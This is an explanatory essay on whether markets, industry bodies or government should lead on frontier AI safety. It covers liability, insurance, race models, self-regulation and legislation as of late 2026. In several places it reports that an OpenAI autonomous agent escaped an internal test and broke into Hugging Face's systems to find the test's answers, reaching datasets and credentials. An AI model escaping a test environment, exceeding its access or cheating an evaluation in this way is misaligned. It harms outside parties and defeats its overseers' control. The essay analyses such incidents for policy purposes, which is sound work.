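# Who should lead on AI safety: markets, industry experts or government

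## Who can set the rules for AI safety

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. The dispute over who should set the rules centres on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and on the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Some of these harms have already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal test of hacking ability, an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

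Some argue that if experts do not take the lead, market forces will settle the matter and may leave serious risks unaddressed. Others worry that people without expertise will impose badly judged constraints on AI products. Some early rules, for instance, identify risky models by the amount of computing power used to train them. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, call such thresholds arbitrary. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* (2026), a review of the research by more than 100 experts, developers can now also improve a model by giving it more computing power while it works on an answer, which a threshold on training may miss.

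Officials setting rules for AI face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for firm evidence, they may leave the public exposed.

### Three tasks that people run together

Leading on AI safety involves deciding which risks matter, writing the technical rules, and enforcing them. These jobs require different skills and kinds of authority.

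Deciding which risks matter is partly a question of fact and partly a choice of values. Researchers can try to measure how much a model would help a novice make a pathogen, but measurements cannot settle how much of that danger a society should accept in return for a better tool for biologists. Beier and MacCarthy would confine the first rules to cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The European Commission's list for the most advanced models also includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, as Help Net Security reports in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). More laboratory work would not resolve this difference, which is largely a disagreement about what the law should protect. Developers now make much of this choice, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision,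 before release, that a risk is acceptable.

Writing the technical rules means turning an aim such as "do not help anyone build a weapon" into specific tests, pass marks and safeguards. Expertise matters most for this work, and companies have much of it. They know what data they trained a model on, what went wrong during development and how the model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this private. Economists call this an information asymmetry, because the developer knows far more about the product than buyers or regulators do.

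Small drafting choices can decide whether a rule covers the case that prompted it. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown of the most powerful systems. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began during a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. Industry insiders' knowledge is also limited. Bengio and colleagues note that computer scientists cannot yet give robust numerical assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, as engineers in mature safety-critical industries often must.

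Enforcement means checking whether companies follow the rules and penalizing them if they do not. This requires access to the companies and power over them. Even a brilliant researcher cannot enforce rules without the power to demand documents. When the rules plainly require a test, a judge with no training in machine learning can fine a company for skipping it.

People who want engineers to design the tests can also want elected politicians to choose the risks and courts to set the fines, because one party doesn't have to do all three jobs. In Beier and MacCarthy's plan, for example, Congress would limit the law to a few grave risks. A neutral technical agency, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would write the standards with advice from companies, academics and civil society. Approved private auditors would examine the models, a government body would issue licences,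 and serious breaches would bring civil and criminal penalties.

### Two readings of the market claim

"Market forces will settle the problem" can be a promise or a warning.

The case for letting markets lead on AI safety is that competition will make products safer. Customers avoid products they do not trust, so a developer with a poor safety record loses business and its rivals have a reason to do better. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at the White House in September 2026, "Safety is how trust is earned." Basu (2026) calls the line the day's credo in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The argument holds only if buyers can tell a safe model from an unsafe one and the harm falls on customers the developer is afraid to lose.

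Read as a warning, the same words mean that competition will decide the outcome by default. If nobody else sets a standard, commercial pressure determines how long companies test their models and when they release them, and the result may or may not be safe. The argument for expert leadership relies on this meaning.

Market pressure can work for some harms and fail for others. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, that customer has an immediate reason to leave. If a model helps a stranger attack a hospital, its developer may lose no customers, because the hospital never bought anything. The hospital's loss is an externality, a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people outside the transaction and is not reflected in its price. Bengio and colleagues give the example of fake intimate images, where the harm falls on the victim rather than on the user or the developer.

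Competition can also produce a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from shared restraint but each gains by defecting. Every developer might prefer that all of them spend another two months on testing, but a developer that waits alone risks losing market share to a less cautious rival. Judging how strong these pressures are requires economic models and evidence about the industry.

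### From no special rules to direct regulation

Most of what governments and companies have tried or proposed falls into five types of arrangement, which offer a wider choice than free markets or state control.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special rules | Legislatures and courts, through general law | Regulators and injured people, mostly after the event | Courts and consumer-protection agencies |
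| Voluntary company policies | Each company for itself | The company, or an auditor it hires | Nobody directly, though customers, investors and staff can leave |
| Industry body with sanctions | The body, for its members | The body's own inspectors | The body, by fine or expulsion |
| Supervised self-regulation | The body, with a public agency's approval | The body, under the agency's eye | The body, with the agency able to overrule it |
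| Direct regulation | The legislature and a public agency | The agency, or auditors it accepts | The agency and the courts |

Much existing law applies to AI even without AI-specific rules. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has acted against companies such as DoNotPay and Air AI over unsubstantiated claims about their AI products. BBB National Programs, in *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026), cites those cases as proof that regulators can act without an AI statute. Victims can also sue. But general law works best when someone can trace the harm. Bengio and colleagues think it uncertain whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, partly because developers, the businesses that build on their models and the final users share responsibility.

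Leading developers are most familiar with voluntary company policies. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Many of the promises are to restrict access to a model or add a safeguard if the model can do a certain dangerous thing. The frameworks differ in which risks they cover, what level of capability triggers a response, and what that response is. These policies are the loosest form of self-regulation, in which an industry writes and applies its own rules.

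A more organised version dates from 29 September 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. The one-page document sets out four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, appoints an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hires an outside auditor or evaluator, and has an independent board committee receive the reports and make sure managers fix the problems. Hiring an outside auditor goes further than a company checking its own work. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text names no common auditor or single method of testing, and that the companies will set the standards themselves at regular meetings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal duty.

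A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) would go further. An SRO is a private body, funded by an industry, that sets rules for its members and penalises those who break them. Its strength depends on the value of membership, because the threat of expulsion deters a company only if customers, insurers or the law treat non-members less favourably. The accord's signatories have agreed to write standards together, which is part of what an SRO does, but none of the four layers gives anyone the power to penalise a company that doesn't meet them.

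Under supervised self-regulation, a public agency must approve the private body's rules and can overrule it. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Industry specialists still draft the rules, and the agency is meant to stop them from going easy on their colleagues. That protection fails under regulatory capture, when the agency comes to serve the interests of the firms it is meant to restrain. Capture can produce demanding rules as well as weak ones. Critics cited in The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* fear demanding rules because the largest developers already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a heavy certification process, and start-ups do not.

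Under direct regulation, the state sets the rules and imposes the penalties. The main working example is the European Union's AI Act, under which the Commission's AI Office can demand technical documents from the makers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines. Several American states have narrower laws, which Tam surveys in *United States*. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

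Government can set the rules for AI safety without having its officials do the technical work. Three bills before the US Congress would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, but they differ on who does the testing and how much the state prescribes. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and hold models to government safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain approval before each release but leave the testing to independent organisations. The FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations and contains no binding federal safety standards.

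Voluntary government review of models fits none of the five rows. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may give federal agencies early access to a model for security tests, and Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* stresses that the order disclaims any power to require a licence. Companies take part by choice, but this is not self-regulation, because officials examine the product and the industry neither writes nor applies a rule. BBB National Programs argues that accountability usually takes more than such a review: standards, transparency, independent evaluation and a way to judge a company's conduct against its promises.

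On 12 June 2026, days after the order, the government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's latest models. It later intervened over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 too. Beier and MacCarthy object to using export controls as a "kill switch" because no statute ties that use to the standards that would govern AI safety generally. In practice, American developers have faced both a voluntary review and a government power to stop them that has no published technical rules.

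### Positions in December 2026

The United States has no binding federal law specifically on frontier AI safety. Signatories of the AI accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January, but the Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), found no clear consensus on what a federal law should contain or whether it should override state law (preemption). The EU has been enforcing its rules for general-purpose models since 2 August, and its AI Office sent developers its first binding requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.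 The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all asked for independent testing before release and a single body to set standards, but they disagree about how much power the government should have over that body.

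## The case that markets will make AI safe

Some supporters of markets think commercial pressure makes special rules for AI unnecessary. Others want governments to use that pressure alongside regulation. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) examines insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' checks as ways to reward careful developers, but does not claim that market forces alone can protect society.

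The simplest economic models of product safety assume that buyers know how dangerous a product is and pay less for a dangerous one. If a flaw costs the average buyer $20 and the maker can fix it for $5, fixing it is profitable. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell have used such models to argue that market forces can partly or wholly replace product liability, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), which uses frontier AI as its test case. In later models, where buyers see less of the risk, companies tend to take too little care.

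### Customers and business buyers

Hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact, show how customers can push developers towards safety. Banks and other cautious customers are reluctant to use a system that makes things up, so a developer that solved the problem would win a lot of business and recover the cost of the research. Customers can judge the result, because researchers publish hallucination rates and reviewers write about which models produce bad code. Trout expects competition to lead developers to fund plenty of safety work on faults like these.

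Customers have much less influence over faults they cannot see. Few know what a company does with their data, and a user may be happy with a chatbot that is slowly reinforcing their delusions. AI developers also partly share a reputation, because people often find it easier to judge an industry than a single product. A careless developer can therefore benefit from its rivals' good name, and one bad accident can hurt every developer.

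Large buyers can demand more than the public can. A bank or government department can refuse to sign a contract until the supplier passes a test, and the supplier either bears the cost of passing or adds it to the price. Tomei and colleagues point to the US military, whose annual budget of $916 billion lets it set safety, performance and reporting requirements for its contractors, including foreign ones. Walmart and Apple also impose conditions on their suppliers. Similarly, AI developers that met set benchmarks for risk could get easier access to big contracts. That would require widely accepted measures of safety, which Tomei and colleagues think the field still has to establish. They also acknowledge that the cost of compliance can keep smaller suppliers out.

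However, buyers negotiate for themselves. Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe have promised to protect business customers against copyright claims over their AI products, which gives the companies a reason to avoid such claims. No customer has the same reason to bargain on behalf of outsiders. And when the buyer is the Pentagon, a government is setting the safety standard, even if it does so through a contract.

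### Investors and auditors

Investors can press for safety before a company has any customers. Due diligence, the inspection an investor carries out before buying into a company, can cover its legal exposure, its security and the quality of its models. Tomei and colleagues express the incentive as a formula:

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

The risk-adjusted value of an investment is RAV = E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected profit, σ(X) is the standard deviation of that profit, a measure of how widely it could vary, and λ is how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. If λ is 1, a project with an expected profit of $100 million and a standard deviation of $50 million is worth $50 million to the investor. If better testing cuts the standard deviation to $20 million, the value rises to $80 million, so the company could spend up to $30 million on the testing without leaving the investor worse off.

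E(X) includes only the investor's own returns, so harm to outsiders affects it only if someone makes the company pay for that harm. During a boom, investors may also underestimate the risk. Tomei and colleagues' main example is BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, which cost the company $65 billion in clean-up and settlements and took $105 billion off its market value. BP had to pay for the clean-up and settlements because it was legally liable. Investors made BP disclose more about its risks only after the spill. Investors also fund faster AI development. Elon Musk's xAI raised $20 billion to accelerate its infrastructure and AI development, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

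Investors and large buyers need reliable information, and auditors can supply it. A company usually pays an outside firm to check its claims, hoping that a good report will attract customers and investment. When the video-call company Zoom came under scrutiny for weak security during the COVID-19 pandemic, it hired two specialist firms to examine its systems and later introduced end-to-end encryption. Zoom had a strong commercial reason to fix the problem and tell its customers, because they were the ones at risk. An AI developer has less to gain from publishing an audit which finds that its model might help a terrorist.

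Auditors also need common standards to check companies against. Tomei and colleagues cite research documenting 43 questionable practices that can misrepresent what an AI system can do without amounting to outright misconduct. They want companies to disclose the same facts in the same form, including where their training data came from, how much they spend each quarter on computing power for safety work, and what they found when they tried to make their own models fail. Without common measures, they warn, AI companies could copy the "greenwashing" seen in environmental investing, where firms appear responsible but change little. They would ask less of start-ups, since one estimate they cite suggests that tripling compliance costs could turn a start-up's 13% operating margin into a 7% loss.

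### Lawsuits and near misses

Lawsuits can protect people who never signed a contract with the developer. If courts make a developer pay for harm to outsiders, it has a reason to keep adding precautions until another dollar of care would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm. But the victim has to find out what happened and prove who caused it. Under a negligence rule, the victim must also show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which strict liability does not require.

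Negligence is a weak rule for an industry with low standards. Trout notes that in practice courts tend to judge reasonable care by what other companies do, so a developer may escape liability because its rivals are careless too. Under either rule, a company also cannot pay more in damages than it has (lawyers call a company that cannot pay what it owes judgment-proof).

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way around that ceiling in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages, a sum beyond the victim's actual loss, when an AI system causes limited harm in a way that could have become a catastrophe. If an agent escaped from a test and did $10 million of damage to another company, the developer would pay the $10 million plus a further sum for the disaster it had risked.

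A court might set the sum by dividing the expected harm from a catastrophe by the chance of a near miss. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion, which makes the expected harm $100 million. If the same system has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a near miss, the court would need to charge $1 billion for the near miss, because a tenth of $1 billion is $100 million. The full expected cost of the catastrophe then falls on the developer while the developer still exists to pay, and the developer can reduce that cost by making near misses rarer.

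This works only if smaller incidents with the same causes come before disasters, so that preventing the incidents helps prevent the disasters. A court would also have to estimate the probability of a kind of disaster that has never happened. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so judges or legislators would have to change the rule. A small developer could not pay a $1 billion award, which is one reason Weil and others want developers to carry insurance.

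### How an insurer could regulate a developer

An insurer bases its premium on the expected loss. If a developer has a 1 in 200 chance each year of owing $2 billion, the expected loss is $10 million a year, and the insurer adds something for its costs, its profit and its doubts about the estimate. A developer that convinces the insurer it has halved the risk could save $5 million a year or more. The annual premium therefore gives managers a reason to reduce the risk of a disaster they might otherwise ignore because it is unlikely.

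When a technology is new, an insurer's uncertainty about the risk can account for most of the price of cover. A cyber insurance policy typically costs between 0.05% and 0.5% of its maximum payout. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects cover for AI catastrophes to cost about 6% to 10%, even for policies that pay out no more than a few hundred million dollars.

Insurers can also impose safety conditions. They can inspect a company, refuse to cover it unless it follows certain practices, reject a claim if it broke the terms, and make it pay the first part of any loss. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. Car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and later lobbied for compulsory airbags. In one American study, drivers who let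 their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer.

But people may take less care when someone else will pay for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout asks when insurers' efforts outweigh moral hazard, so that buying insurance reduces harm overall.

Insurers can make AI safer only where companies would otherwise be too careless. Trout thinks companies are most likely to take too little care over rare disasters that hurt people who aren't their customers, because customers already punish everyday faults. In December 2025, Trout gave as one example a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. The breach of Hugging Face seven months later was similar.

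The insurer must also find it cheaper to prevent harm than to fight claims. Tomei and colleagues treat cyber insurance as a precedent for AI, because insurers charge more to firms with poor security or refuse to cover them. But Trout cites evidence that these insurers have also helped clients hire lawyers who hide damaging information, which reduces what a firm owes and makes everyone less safe. Clear and strict liability gives insurers fewer opportunities to do this.

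Loss prevention also depends on the kind of insurer. Insurers put more work into a few large policies than into many small ones. Specialists do better than generalists, and mutuals, which belong to their policyholders, have the best record of preventing losses. Competition can weaken prevention, because rivals may use safety research that an insurer paid for to undercut it.

Finally, developers have to buy insurance against the right risks, and Trout doubts they will do this on their own. Overconfident companies tend to buy too little. AI developers' existing policies almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure, one of the catastrophes that most worry experts. In 2025 insurers such as Munich Re and the start-up Armilla were selling AI policies, but these covered only small and medium losses to customers.

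Trout therefore proposes a law requiring the few frontier developers to insure against named catastrophes, for perhaps $2 billion or more each. The law would bar them from using captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse policies much above $500 million, so the government would encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer they would own jointly, and threaten to make the insurance industry share the risk if they did not. A looser law, under which many companies carried about $100 million of general AI cover, would achieve little. Insurers would exclude the catastrophes if the law let them, and would mostly wait for claims before studying the risks.

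Even the stricter law would leave a lot uncovered. No commercial insurer can cover human extinction, and Trout puts the limit for a single company at about $20 billion. Insurers also do badly with unforeseen dangers, as they did with terrorism before September 2001. Nor did insurance prevent the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, which American Nuclear Insurers already covered. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though it did not fund the research. The plan also needs a legal mandate, a ban on captives and a threat to the insurance industry, so it is poor support for the view that governments can leave AI to the market.

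### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks one company can create market pressure for safety by setting an example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls this a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. His main example, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

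The first company to take a safety precaution bears the cost. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT came out, and that he thought the delay had real commercial consequences.

AI companies sometimes follow a rival's lead on safety. Outlook India reports that after Amodei called for outside evaluators with employee-level access to AI companies, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would adopt the idea. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have safety frameworks that resemble Anthropic's, but Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that the companies may have arrived at them separately under similar regulatory pressure. Recruits and customers also need to know whether companies follow the practices they announce. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says the companies have let evaluators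 in but haven't given them the full access the companies promised.

Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback, because a leading company gains influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as to adopt better practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks spreading them doesn't make up for the faster race. Amodei says the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company not in the lead, and Mowshowitz sees that as a reason not to race for first place.

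They disagree partly about whether safety can improve as fast as the models do. By September 2026 Amodei had concluded that safety was falling behind and that companies had to slow down. In November he called for legislation requiring risk assessments and outside audits, and rejected the idea that liability alone could ensure safety.

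## Why markets may leave the largest risks unaddressed

Market incentives for AI safety depend on careless developers losing something, such as customers, investors or a lawsuit. But a company can't lose more than it has, so once a disaster is bad enough to bankrupt it, making the disaster ten times worse doesn't increase what it stands to lose. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all working at OpenAI at the time, point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that AI companies might therefore give too little weight to catastrophes.

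### How much a judgment-proof company would spend

A simple calculation can show how large this effect might be. The numbers are illustrative and do not estimate any real risk.

Suppose a developer that spends nothing on safety has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of harm. Each $100 million of safety spending divides the remaining risk by about 2.7 (the mathematical constant e). If the developer spends x, the chance of catastrophe is

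p·e^(−x/c)

where p is 0.1% and c is $100 million.

Society pays for the safety work and also bears the expected harm. If H is the size of the catastrophe, the total cost is

x + H·p·e^(−x/c)

More spending is worthwhile as long as another dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected harm, which is true until x reaches c·ln(H·p/c), where ln is the natural logarithm. With no safety spending, the expected harm H·p is $10 billion, or 100 times c. The best amount for society to spend is therefore c·ln(100), about $461 million, which leaves a 0.001% chance of catastrophe.

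Suppose the developer is worth $400 billion, would lose all of it in the catastrophe, and cares only about that loss. With no safety spending, its expected loss is $400 million, or 4c. It therefore spends c·ln(4), about $139 million, which leaves a 0.025% chance of catastrophe. That is 25 times the risk society would choose, because the harm is 25 times what the developer can lose.

The developer saves $322 million on safety and adds $2.4 billion to the expected harm. One more dollar of safety spending would prevent $25 of expected harm, but only $1 of that would be the developer's own loss. A smaller developer, with less than $100 billion to lose, would spend nothing, because even the first dollar of safety work would save it less than a dollar.

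A company that can and must pay for the whole harm would spend as much on safety as society would want. If the catastrophe would cost $300 billion and courts would make the developer pay all of it, both amounts would be c·ln(3), about $110 million. But if victims could prove who was responsible only one time in ten, the developer would expect to pay a tenth as much and would again spend nothing on safety.

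Markets and courts handle small, traceable harms, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files, better than catastrophes. A developer could also afford to compensate the victim of a fake intimate image, but the victim may never learn which model produced it.

The calculation assumes the developer knows the risk. Askell and colleagues warn that an overconfident company will spend too little on preventing even the harms it would have to pay for. But the people who run AI companies also care about not hurting anyone, and Askell and colleagues regard a company driven only by profit as a worst case.

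### Lawsuits or safety rules

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell argued that whether the law needs safety rules as well as lawsuits to control a risk depends on who knows more about the risk, whether companies can pay for the harm, whether they are likely to be sued, and how much each system costs to run.

Lawsuits work best when companies understand their risks better than officials do, because the threat of damages leaves companies free to choose their own precautions. Frontier developers know more about their models than regulators do, which favours liability. Askell and colleagues add that regulators who cannot assess a system may make the rules too strict or too lax. But Weil notes in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that even developers can't verify whether a model is aligned, meaning that it has the goals they intended.

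Companies could not pay in full for the damage from a catastrophe, which is a reason to favour safety rules. Compulsory insurance would cover little of the shortfall, since Trout's limit of about $20 billion for one company is far below $10 trillion in damage.

Another reason to favour rules for many AI harms is that victims are unlikely to sue. They cannot sue if they don't know who hurt them, and few will sue if a widespread harm affects each of them only slightly. Askell and colleagues give the example of AI reducing trust in online sources, which would be hard to blame on any one company. AI could also harm future generations, who cannot sue anyone today.

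Liability usually costs less to run than regulation, because courts get involved only after someone has been hurt, while a regulator has to check careful companies as well as careless ones. Frontier AI has few developers to check, though checking them takes scarce specialists. The possible benefit of regulation is also large. In the illustrative example, a regulator that got the developer to spend the best amount for society on safety could cost up to about $2.1 billion and still leave society better off.

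Shavell concluded that the best policy would usually combine liability with regulation. His conditions suggest relying mostly on liability for an AI product's everyday faults, and on safety rules for catastrophes that a developer could not pay for. But whoever writes those rules would have to understand the risks well enough to do so.

### How a race can make developers less careful

So far the developer has had no rivals. When it has competitors, being cautious also puts its lead at risk. Askell and colleagues list several advantages of being first. The leader can patent its inventions or keep them secret, make it inconvenient for customers to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers before its rivals do.

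Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.6, its AI has a 60% chance of being safe and a 40% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

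In the model, a team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it gives to a rival's safe victory depends on its enmity, which ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If enmity is 1 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the follower can win by choosing a level just under 0.5. To prevent this, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.3, where the follower cannot get ahead even by giving up safety altogether. The chance of disaster is then 70%. If enmity is only 0.5, the follower has less reason to risk disaster, and the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a close race between hostile teams is the most dangerous.

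Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that adding teams can also increase the danger, especially when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. The danger also grows when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that can see a rival close behind has more reason to cut safety than one that doesn't know its position. AI companies needn't keep their safety work secret, though. Askell and colleagues think openness about a company's intentions and precautions can build trust, which is different from publishing how close it is to winning.

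In the model, the race has a finishing line and a single winner. Askell and colleagues caution that AI companies may instead compete indefinitely, and that being first may not be worth much, because later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Drug companies also want to reach the market quickly but do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. They worry most about a sudden leap in AI, which could put one developer years ahead before customers or courts had time to react.

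Some evidence suggests that competition has made AI developers hurry. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI had significantly sped up its vetting of new models over the last few years as competition intensified. Better tools could partly explain the faster vetting, so it does not prove that the company became less careful.

### What makes cooperation more likely

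Askell and colleagues treat careful development as cooperation, and cutting corners as defection. They identify five things that make a company more likely to cooperate:

- It is more confident that its rivals will be careful too.
- It expects to gain more if everyone is careful.
- It expects to lose less if it is careful and its rivals are not.
- It expects to gain less from cutting corners while its rivals are careful.
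- It expects a worse result if everyone cuts corners.

Suppose two developers each choose between full and shortened testing. With illustrative numbers, each earns 8 if both test fully and 4 if both shorten testing. If only one shortens testing, it earns 10 and the other earns 2. Each developer earns more by shortening testing, whatever its rival does, so both do it and earn 4 instead of 8.

Now suppose customers punish a developer that cuts testing short when its rival doesn't, so that it earns 7 instead of 10. A developer then expects to earn more by testing fully if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If a regulator instead fines each developer 3 for cutting testing short, a developer earns more by testing fully whatever its rival does, so neither has to trust the other.

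Even without a fine, companies can build trust over time. If they deal with each other repeatedly, they can reward care and retaliate against carelessness, which makes cooperation easier than in a single round. But each company has to be able to tell whether its rival is cooperating. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unclear in AI development, where care is a matter of degree and a company may underinvest in safety without meaning to.

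### When competition makes AI safer

Competition can also increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one provider supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it in customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers reputational damage or pays a fine. In the paper's basic model, the provider does neither.

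The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model, and this training benefits every agency. Each agency then negotiates a fee with the provider and decides how much safety training to add for its own chatbot and how much to sell. More training data makes accidents rarer, but each additional example helps less than the one before.

An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from its rivals. Those customers add to the agency's profit, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when they switch. Agencies therefore tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit.

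Tsoy's formulas can show how much more. Cutting costs is worth more to a single agency than to the industry by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

where m is the number of agencies and γ measures how similar their products are, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. With five agencies and a γ of 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. If doubling the safety data halves the cost of avoidable accidents, and the provider supplies little of the data itself, each agency uses about 1.5 times as much safety data as would be most profitable for the industry.

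More competition does not always improve safety. Additional rivals reduce each agency's sales, so the agency has less to gain from preventing accidents and may spend less on safety. With enough agencies, total safety spending can rise again, because the provider's training then benefits many paying customers.

The provider may spend too little on training because it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose extra training would cost it $6 million and be worth $10 million to the agencies. If the provider can raise its fees by only half of that benefit, it would get $5 million, which is less than the training costs, so it wouldn't do the training. The agencies would gain by jointly paying a little more, but they face another collective action problem because each negotiates its fee separately.

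Making the provider liable for accidents might not increase safety spending. Tsoy finds that if the law moved some of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, it would raise its fees to compensate, and safety spending would stay the same. Adding new liability would increase safety spending if training could prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it could reduce safety spending by making the whole business less profitable.

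Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The economic model covers faults such as toxic replies and bad advice, which become steadily rarer with more training data and which cost money for the business using the AI. Its main results compare safety spending with the level that would maximize the industry's profits, or profits and consumers' gains combined. Neither measure includes the direct harm that accidents do to consumers or outsiders. The model gives a good reason to expect competition to reduce everyday faults, but it doesn't show whether a developer would spend enough to prevent a catastrophe.

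### Who paid for the Hugging Face breach

An AI developer can harm other companies, as the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

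Hugging Face bore the direct damage and had to investigate. OpenAI said the breach affected none of its own customers' data, products or services (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents*). Its customers therefore had no direct loss to punish it for. OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face published its disclosure. By then, Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 events without identifying the model responsible, and it learned which model it was only when OpenAI came forward.

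Hugging Face faced few of the usual obstacles to a lawsuit. Weil points out that OpenAI had identified itself, had publicly described its decision to weaken the models' safeguards, and had enough money to pay. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable even if it had hired and trained the employee carefully. But the law does not treat an AI agent as an employee, so Hugging Face would probably have to prove that OpenAI or its staff were negligent.

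Experts disagree about whether OpenAI was careless. Some security researchers blame a badly configured test environment (Jacobs, 2026, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*), while Weil thinks OpenAI's precautions were "not obviously careless". An ordinary negligence claim might succeed if the researchers are right, but if Weil is right, Hugging Face could have to bear the cost even though OpenAI could easily pay it. This is one reason Weil favours strict liability.

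Hugging Face chose not to sue. Instead, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish full records of what the agents did and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence research. When Jacobs wrote about the requests, OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either. It published a technical report on the breach in late August.

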